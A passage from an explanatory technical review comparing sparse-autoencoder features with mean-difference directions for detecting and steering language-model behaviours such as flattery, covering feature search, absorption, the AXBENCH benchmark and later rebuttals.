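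The cosine between e₁ and d₁ is 0.8. Mistakenly steering with e₁ instead of d₁ would add about 1.56 times the flattery vector and subtract 0.94 times the enthusiasm vector. In a real dictionary, thousands of decoder vectors share a space of a few thousand dimensions, so no encoder vector can be at right angles to the decoder vectors of all the other features. This leaves small scores even when the feature is absent, which the threshold is meant to remove.

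The clamping that Templeton and colleagues used sets the feature's activity to a chosen value a:

h′ = h + (a − f)d

This adds a large push where the feature is inactive and a small one where it is already strongly active. Setting a to zero turns the feature off.

### Searching by label

The quickest way to find a feature is to search the descriptions that a language model has written from the examples that activate each feature most strongly. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page, for example, offers this search. Searching needs no contrast data and can turn up candidates the researcher hadn't thought of.

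The descriptions tend to be better for words than for behaviours. A feature's activity is measured on each token separately, so a summary of its strongest examples tends to describe the highlighted word. A flattery feature that peaks on "brilliant" may be labelled as positive adjectives, and a search for "flattery" would miss it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work on autoencoders trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, which would suit behaviours that no single token shows.

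Features with similar labels can also have different effects. In a May 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar labels. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they steered negatively with it on a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to represent blue, but the examples that activated one of them most strongly were not specifically about blue. The researchers chose the groups for this property, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

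A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes the same point about the automatic scores that researchers use to grade labels.

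### Searching by contrast

With contrast data, the researcher can ignore the labels at first. The procedure is to run both sets of texts through the model and the encoder, average each feature's activity over each set, and compare the averages. Suppose three features have these averages:

| Feature | With flattery | Without flattery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Punctuation | 9.0 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
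| Topic | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Flattery features rank highest when the features are sorted by how much more active they are on flattering replies than on non-flattering ones. Sorting by activity on flattering replies alone selects punctuation features, because they are strongly active in any text.

Real dictionaries contain many features like the punctuation one. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features specific to a language such as Portuguese, and found that many of the most active features responded to punctuation or whitespace in every language. They discarded any feature that was also consistently active on sequences of random tokens, which they used in place of text in other languages. With 100 sentences per language on Llama 3.1 8B, this filter removed nearly all the candidates and typically left fewer than five features per language. Removing a language's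 top two features from the activations made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected the others.

Random tokens would be a poor contrast for flattery. Comparing against them would filter out punctuation features, but not features for politeness, second-person address or chat replies in general. Removing those requires a comparison with the plain replies.

Contrast search is closely related to the mean difference. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, the difference between the two average rebuilt activations equals the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's difference in activity. In the toy example:

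rebuilt mean difference = 2.8 d(flattery) + 0.4 d(punctuation) + 0.1 d(topic)

Choosing the top feature means keeping only the largest term, though one can also keep several. The contrast data still has the same confounds, but they now appear as separate, labelled features. If the flattering replies were longer, a length feature would appear in the ranking, and the researcher could skip it.

A confound can still rank first. If a length feature averaged 12.0 on the flattering replies and 9.0 on the plain ones, its difference of 3.0 would exceed the flattery feature's 2.8. Dividing each difference by the feature's average on the flattering replies would rank flattery first again, with 0.93 against 0.25 for length. But this method also gives the maximum score of 1 to a feature that is active on just one flattering reply and no plain ones.

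Dictionaries also have so many features that some can separate two small sets of texts by chance. If a feature's activity were random, it would be higher on all five flattering replies than on all five plain ones with a probability of 1 in 252. Among 16,384 such features, about 65 would separate the two sets perfectly. Real features are mostly inactive, which lowers the number, but the remedy is still to use more examples and check the chosen feature on texts not used in the search. The dead salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to this error. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

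### Choosing the best classifier

A third option is to test each feature as a detector on labelled examples and keep the one that classifies them best. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tried this on identifying the first letter of a word, a task with a known answer for every token. They also tried a shortcut, which was to train a linear probe for each letter and take the feature whose encoder vector was closest in direction to the probe. The two procedures gave similar results.

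For each letter, one or a few features clearly stood out. But none performed as well as the probe in any of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google trained on its open Gemma 2 models. When a dictionary had few active features per token, the chosen features were usually right when active but missed many cases. With more active features per token, they detected more cases but also gave more false positives.

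These three kinds of search all find features useful for detecting a behaviour. A researcher who wants to steer the model can instead select features by their effect on its output.

### Splitting and absorption

A behaviour may not correspond to any single feature. As dictionaries grow, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, so "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a capital L and with a lowercase l. Similarly, flattery could split into praise for the user's question, the user's writing and the user personally. A detector based on one of these features would be accurate for that kind of praise but would miss the others.

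Splitting shows up when a classifier does much better with two features than with only the best one. Chanin and colleagues found that allowing a second feature raised the score sharply for "L" but left it roughly constant for "N". By contrast, English may be spread over many features. Wong and colleagues found fewer features specific to English than to other languages, and removing them barely affected the model's predictions of English. They suggest that the model entangles English with general concepts, which would explain the spread.

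Absorption is harder to notice. A feature appears to track a broad concept but is inactive on some examples of it, because a narrower feature is active in its place. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tokens that start with S and the share of tokens starting with S that are flagged, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", which activated a feature for that specific word instead.

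The sparsity penalty can make a "starts with S" feature stay inactive on the word "short". Suppose perpendicular unit vectors s and w represent "starts with S" and "short", so the word's activation is s + w. One dictionary uses two active features, with decoder vectors s and w. Another gives the "short" feature the decoder vector s + w and leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive. The second dictionary reconstructs the activation equally well and has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses only one active feature.

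To stay inactive on "short", the "starts with S" feature needs an encoder vector such as s − w, which gives a score of 1 on other words starting with S and 0 on "short". Its decoder vector is still s. Absorption therefore makes the broad feature worse at detecting words that start with S, though its decoder vector can still represent only that property. Switching on the narrow "short" feature also adds the "starts with S" direction, which its label doesn't mention.

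Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a small simulation with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they made one concept occur only alongside a more common one, absorption appeared between those two and did not affect the other two. In the real example, the decoder vector of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect after they removed the part of its vector along the probe's direction.

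"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every dictionary it tested, hundreds in all, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Its evidence comes from spelling, so it doesn't show how often absorption affects features for behaviours. But absorption can occur when one concept always implies another, which is common. Praise for code is always praise, for example, so a feature for praising code could fire in code reviews in place of the flattery feature. A test set with few code reviews would barely show the loss. Reporting the share of cases detected separately for each kind of flattery would reveal it.

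### Missing features and training data

A dictionary may also have no entry for the behaviour, because training favours features that most reduce the squared error averaged over all tokens, whether or not they interest the researcher. Suppose a punctuation feature has an activity of 2 on 5% of tokens, and a flattery feature would have an activity of 10 on one token in a million. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the punctuation feature reduces the average error by 0.05 × 2² = 0.2, which is 2,000 times the flattery feature's reduction of 0.000001 × 10² = 0.0001.

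The training data therefore matters a great deal. *Qwen-Scope* trains all of its dictionaries on pretraining text, and most of them on base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. An assistant's refusals, apologies and praise for the user are rarer in such text than in conversations, and the base model may represent them differently. A dictionary trained on a chat model's own conversations would be a better place to look for them.

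When a contrast search finds no feature with a clear difference, or finds only features for single words, the dictionary may lack a feature for the behaviour. The mean difference on the same data is a useful check. If it separates held-out texts well and no feature does, the model's activations carry information about the behaviour that no single feature captures.

### Rebuilding error

The rebuilt activation ĥ is never exactly h. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a model predicts text when one layer's activations are replaced with their rebuilt versions. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had worked on TopK autoencoders, basically agreed with this way of measuring the drop in performance. Neel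 Nanda, who co-wrote the JumpReLU work, replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that the autoencoders could be useful anyway.

Steering with a single feature avoids this damage, which occurs only if the researcher passes ĥ to the next layer instead of h. Adding αd to h changes the activation only along d and keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The reconstruction error is still a limitation when reading a behaviour from the features, because they don't represent any part of the behaviour that lies in the error.

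### Available dictionaries and their cost

Few researchers train their own dictionaries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, gave the high cost of training a full set as a reason for releasing theirs. The main public collections cover these models:

| Collection | Models | Coverage | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (August 2024) | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All layers of 2B and 9B, some of 27B | Mostly base, some chat for 9B |
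| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All layers | Base |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All layers | Base and chat |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All layers | Base, except chat for 27B |

For assistant behaviours, Gemma Scope 2 is the natural first choice because every autoencoder for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model (Google DeepMind, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) again used JumpReLU. The collection also uses Matryoshka training, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each rebuild the activation, which encourages broad features to stay whole. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page credits this training with detecting more useful concepts and resolving flaws. Before this release, the team had already made fundamental research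 on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The weights are free, and Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page shows how to load a dictionary in a few lines of code. The main practical difficulty is size. A dictionary with 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers holds about 537 million numbers in its encoder and decoder vectors, or roughly 1 gigabyte at two bytes each. One dictionary for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would hold about 19 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model. But steering at one layer needs only one decoder vector, and a ReLU or JumpReLU feature can be read from its encoder vector, bias and threshold alone. With TopK, reading one feature means scoring all of them to see whether it is among the k highest.

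Each dictionary works only for the model and layer it was trained on, so a researcher with a different model has to train a new one or use another method.

*Qwen-Scope* steers a model by using contrast search to find the features with the largest differences, then adding αd to the activation. In one demonstration, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked features by their activity on the faulty reply and suppressed a strongly active one for Chinese. The reply then stayed in English. In another demonstration, they strengthened a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. Both are single examples without success rates. The first also skipped the contrast step, and ranking by activity alone would have picked punctuation in the toy table.

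### Do networks need untangling first?

The original case for dictionaries was that a network's own neurons, the hidden units in the feed-forward part of each layer, mix unrelated concepts. Turner, Wu and Batson still started from this premise in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence and can study neurons directly. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose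 by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

The replies have mostly questioned how far these results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and wants to see tests on gibberish and jailbreak prompts.

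Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, behaviour directions lie in the residual stream, where many neurons write to the same few thousand dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the stream but not in the neurons. If so, residual-stream activations still need to be separated into concepts, and the neurons can serve as a ready-made dictionary because each one adds a fixed vector to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this use of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steering with their output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and it required no dictionary training.

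## The two methods compared on 500 concepts

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues built AXBENCH, a fair test of sparse autoencoder features against mean differences. It uses the same concepts, layers and way of changing the activations for both. Features chosen by their labels did worse than mean differences at both detecting concepts and steering the model, and an instruction in the prompt steered far better than either. Much of the later work has tried to determine whether the features themselves or only the way of choosing them caused the poor results.

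### How the benchmark works

The concepts are Neuronpedia's labels for features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". Wu and colleagues drew 500 labels for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Every concept so chosen comes with a feature that is supposed to represent it. A behaviour that a researcher picks freely may have no such feature, so this choice of concepts favours sparse autoencoders. It also puts them at a disadvantage when a label is misleading, because the feature will fail a test built from that label.

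For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies to random instructions and worked the concept into each one. The 72 negative examples are ordinary replies from the Gemma model and are the same for every concept. The training data for one concept costs less than a cent.

The positive and negative examples are only loosely matched, because different models wrote them in answer to different instructions. For a programming concept, all the positive examples answer programming instructions, while 70% of the negative ones answer general instructions. The mean difference captures these differences along with the concept. The benchmark therefore measures how well a mean difference works with loosely matched data, and better-matched data might well raise its scores. Xenos and colleagues got better steering on AXBENCH concepts by subtracting a grand mean over many concepts.

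The detection test uses about 72 further examples per concept, including *hard negatives*. GPT-4o mini writes these replies by choosing a word related to the concept and using it in an unrelated sense. For a concept about banking, a hard negative might be a reply about a river bank. The training data contains no hard negatives, so a method can't learn to reject them during training.

### Reading

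Wu and colleagues define a passage's score as its highest token score, although their results section describes an average. They chose features in two ways. The *label-chosen* feature is the one whose label supplied the concept. The *data-chosen* feature has the highest AUROC on the 144 training examples, whatever its label. The table gives the average AUROC over the concepts at each layer.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
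|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Joint training (ReFT-r1) | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| Data-chosen feature | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
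| Label-chosen feature | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single vector for reading and writing together. The differences among the top three methods are not statistically significant.

Features chosen by their labels could score badly because the dictionary has no good feature for the concept, or because the label describes its feature wrongly. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used data to choose the features, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries usually did contain a feature that tracked the concept. This suggests that the labels were the problem. Searching 16,000 or more features with only 144 examples risks chance matches like those in the dead salmon study, but the AUROC was measured on separate test data, so most of the choices must have generalised.

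A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914, so a score above 0.9 is less impressive here than it looks. Most of these concepts can be recognised from the words used, and Wu and colleagues note that such a classifier can also exploit statistical quirks of machine-written text.

Rare concepts are harder to detect. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, and measured the F1 score. It fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79 for mean differences, depending on the layer, and from 0.70–0.78 to 0.24–0.32 for label-chosen features. Sparse features did not cope better with rarity, even though they are inactive on most text.

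### Writing

For the steering test, the models answer ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection of general user requests. They write up to 128 tokens at each of 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o mini then gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: how well the reply includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

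score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the question scores 0. In every case, Wu and colleagues added a vector to the activations; for features, they used the decoder vector. They chose the strength separately for each method and concept using five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
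|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Label-chosen feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Data-chosen feature | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

A reply scores 0 if any of its three ratings is zero, and between 1 and 2 otherwise. The mean-difference average of 0.239 therefore means that between 12% and 24% of replies avoided a zero rating. The range is 8% to 17% for label-chosen features and 45% to 89% for prompting. By this standard, steering with either a mean difference or a single feature usually failed.

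The mean difference's lead over label-chosen features varies by layer. In head-to-head comparisons on the same concept, with ties counted as half a win, the mean difference won 63% of the time at layer 10 of the 2B model, 64% at layer 20 of the 9B model, and only 52% at layer 31 of the 9B model.

Choosing features with data raised the AUROC for detecting concepts by 0.22 but slightly lowered the steering score. The contrast is sharper for the linear probe, which has an AUROC of 0.940 but the lowest steering score in the table. A direction can separate two sets of texts even if the model's later layers don't respond to it.

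ReFT-r1 learned from the same 144 examples as the mean difference and steered more than twice as well. During training, it adds its vector to the activations, scaled by the highest detection scores in the text, and adjusts the vector to make the positive replies more likely. It therefore directly optimises the effect on the model's output, which neither subtraction nor feature search does. Poor data alone can't explain the mean difference's low score, because the same data yielded a better steering direction.

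In the prompting method, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction to include the concept, and the Gemma model receives it before the user's request. The method's score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model. Prompting is a demanding baseline because these models have been trained to follow instructions, but it is also what most people would try first.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether adding the decoder vector put features at a disadvantage, since Templeton and colleagues had clamped them instead. Clamping lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.088, although the gap narrowed on the larger model. They conceded that the features' low scores were partly due to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual tokens.

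### Input features and output features

In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They distinguish *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model is processing, from *output features*, which mainly change what the model writes next. Labels come from the texts that activate a feature, so they describe what it responds to. Searching by label, or by activity on contrast data, can therefore return a feature that detects the concept but does little to produce it in the model's output.

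Their measures of both roles start from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a decoder vector to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The feature appears to promote the 20 highest-scoring tokens. For one feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the top tokens are variants of "hair".

The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature most strongly in a set of sentences. It is the fraction of those tokens that also appear among the 20. The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", switch the feature on very strongly, and look at the predicted next token. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary,

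P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature switched on − P without it

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. Without steering, the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens has rank 400 and probability 0.0001, so P is 0.00006. With the feature switched on, "hair" has rank 1 and probability 0.8, so P is 0.999 × 0.8, or about 0.80. The output score is also about 0.80. Rank hardly matters for a token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that the steered model's next word is one the feature was expected to promote. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

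The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it made the model complete "She saw a" as a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. It had no clear effect at medium strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

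Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of both Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both, and those that did tended to steer oddly. A feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", which often follows that word.

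The first test of whether the output score predicts steering was to count how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text over all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 over features with an output score of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular, because both the score and the count are higher when a feature promotes the same 20 tokens. AXBENCH provides a more independent check, because its judge checks the text for the concept named in the feature's label.

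On AXBENCH, Arad and colleagues removed features with output scores below a threshold and averaged the steering scores of the rest for both layers of the 9B model. They copied the mean-difference scores from the original benchmark.

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, from Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Label-chosen features, from Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
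| Label-chosen features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, features scored well above the mean difference at both layers. At layer 31, they also beat ReFT-r1, which scored 0.401. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes sparse autoencoders competitive with supervised methods.

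### How much of the gain comes from the filter

That improvement is the difference between unfiltered features in the old setup and filtered features in the new one, so it combines two changes. The third row of the table separates them. At layer 20, the new setup raised the score by 0.102 and the filter raised it by a further 0.253. At layer 31, the setup added 0.247 and the filter only 0.083, so about three quarters of the rise came from the setup. Within the new setup, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

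Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher unfiltered scores. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini. They also took instructions from datasets that match the concept's genre, so a mathematical concept was paired with a mathematical problem, which may make the concept easier to include in the response.

The order of averaging could matter even more. AXBENCH takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each reply. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test replies, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose two replies are fluent, but one is full of the concept and ignores the instruction (rated 2, 0 and 2), while the other follows the instruction and leaves out the concept (rated 0, 2 and 2). Scored separately, both get 0. If the ratings are averaged first,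 they become 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it raises it most when replies fail in different ways. This may happen when steering towards the concept makes the model less likely to follow the instruction.

This undermines the comparison with the mean difference, whose scores come from the old setup, but not the comparison between filtered and unfiltered features, which Arad and colleagues scored the same way. If the new setup raised the mean difference's scores by the same ratio as those of unfiltered features, the mean difference would score about 0.49 at layer 20 and 0.44 at layer 31, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the filtered features. This is a rough estimate, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, but most of the filtered features' apparent lead depends on assuming that the mean difference would have gained nothing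 from the new setup.

The two averages also cover different concepts. The mean-difference score covers all 500 concepts at a layer, while the filtered score covers only those whose features passed the filter, because each AXBENCH concept belongs to one feature. Arad and colleagues don't report how many passed. In their sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and the best AXBENCH scores came at a threshold of 0.1. The removed concepts may well be hard for any method, since a concept tied to a few recognisable words is probably easier to insert with a mean difference too.

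Coverage may be a bigger problem at layer 20, where the filter helped most. That layer is about halfway through the 9B model's 42 layers, where output features are rare. Layer 31 is in the last third, where output features are common, so a filter has less to remove and less room to improve results.

A fair comparison would rerun the mean difference on the surviving concepts with the same judge, instructions and scoring. Until then, the result supports only the narrower claim that the output score can predict, with little compute, which features will steer. This is useful to know before spending time on a feature. But the AXBENCH test only discarded weak features and did not include a search for better ones for the same concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature was discarded still has to find another feature or method.

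### Token confidence

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether better labels would solve the problem. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score each autoencoder's interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then use the description to predict which new texts activate it. They measured steering with the AXBENCH procedure.

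More interpretable dictionaries steered slightly better. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two dictionaries also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and disappeared among the densest.

Wang and colleagues then proposed a selection rule that ignores what a feature means. They switch the feature on and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. In the version that worked best, confidence depends only on the probability of the most likely token:

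C = −log(highest probability)

change = C with the feature switched on − C without it

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. Features that cause large changes in C, in either direction, are candidates for steering. Unlike the output score, the change in C doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely, so a feature that raises the probability of a comma to nearly 1 would also qualify. Wang and colleagues therefore test how well groups of candidates steer the model, and keep the best group for each dictionary.

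| Selection rule | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper's headline figure is a 52.52% improvement for token confidence over the output score. This matches the average difference, in percentage points, between the two rules' gains over no selection. Comparing the steering scores directly gives smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The output score did better than token confidence in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and autoencoder design, most clearly for one design on Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 0.389 against 0.143.

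Both rules kept the same number of features, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with no selection, which again covers more concepts. Selecting features by output score also roughly doubled the steering score in these new dictionaries, which is good evidence that this rule works beyond Gemma Scope. But the study did not include mean differences, so it can't show whether selected features outperform them.

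Among the features selected for token confidence, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. A clear label helps us understand what a feature responds to, but it is little help in choosing among dictionaries once the weak features have been removed.

### A rerun with labels from people

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) took a different approach to bad labels. They labelled features with the tags that users had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They ignored rare tags, removed features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

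Gemma 2 9B was steered at layers 17 and 32 using sparser dictionaries than AXBENCH had used, with about 10 active features per token. In the original benchmark, LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains small additions to the model's weights, had scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the two layers of the 9B model. The features scored about as well as LoRA for several of the 11 sites. Prompting still did better, and its score also rose with the new labels.

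Simple tags such as "baseball" may be easier for both the steered model and the judge than Neuronpedia's descriptions, which would raise every method's scores. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because the rating for including the concept rose more for features than for prompting, nearly closing the gap. They also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the results were largely consistent with the low scores that Wu and colleagues had found. This makes it less likely that a faulty setup caused those low scores, and more likely that the much higher unfiltered scores of Arad and colleagues came from their own scoring.

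In the ablations, removing the output-score filter lowered performance only modestly, and features chosen through the tags steered better than random ones even under their old labels. Choosing features by what activates them therefore worked fairly well in this setting, whereas in AXBENCH data-chosen features were no better than label-chosen ones. The results differ possibly because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches, while AXBENCH needed a feature for every concept on its list.

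Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength for each feature separately, because they did not expect one value to suit every feature. They describe AXBENCH as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also took their mean-difference scores from the original benchmark, so their study does not show how a mean difference would perform on the same tags.

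The judge is another source of uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept rating of 0 to some replies that plainly matched the target topic. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give higher scores than GPT-4o mini on some ratings, though there was no clear bias toward either method.

### From topics to behaviours

The AXBENCH concepts are mostly topics and kinds of token, such as error messages, a bridge or financial terms. Steering succeeds when the reply mentions the concept, which suits features that promote particular words. Refusing, flattering and giving in to pressure have no particular words. A flattering reply can use the same words as a plain one, and a refusal must change what the model does with the request, which would be scored on AXBENCH as failing to follow the instruction. The benchmark also only tests adding a concept, while safety work often needs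 to remove a behaviour. The methods may therefore rank differently on behaviours than on topics.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) tests steering on tasks somewhat closer to behaviours: sentiment, toxic language, and questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. It also includes an ordinary mean difference, and it steers with groups of features instead of one.

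Researchers usually build such a group by taking the top k features from a contrast search. Liu and colleagues found that increasing k stopped helping after a point and sometimes hurt. They also kept the top 50 features and, 32 times, drew another 50 at random from those ranked just below. Some of these groups beat the original top 100, so the ranking was missing useful features.

They attribute this to feature splitting, because only some of a concept's narrow features may rank highly, even though all of them steer similarly. To address this, they start with the highest-ranked features and add each one's nearest neighbours, the features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. They give less similar neighbours less weight. The table shows the percentage of successful replies when the starting group contains the features whose average activity differs most.

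| Model and method | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 |
| Mean difference | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| Group of features | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 |
| Group with neighbours | 68.6 | 62.7 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no steering | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean difference | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Group of features | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
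| Group with neighbours | 59.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |

The neighbours add little. Across both models, all three tasks and four ways of ranking features, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and 19 of the 24 were below 2 points. On the newer Gemma 3 12B, neighbours helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by small amounts.

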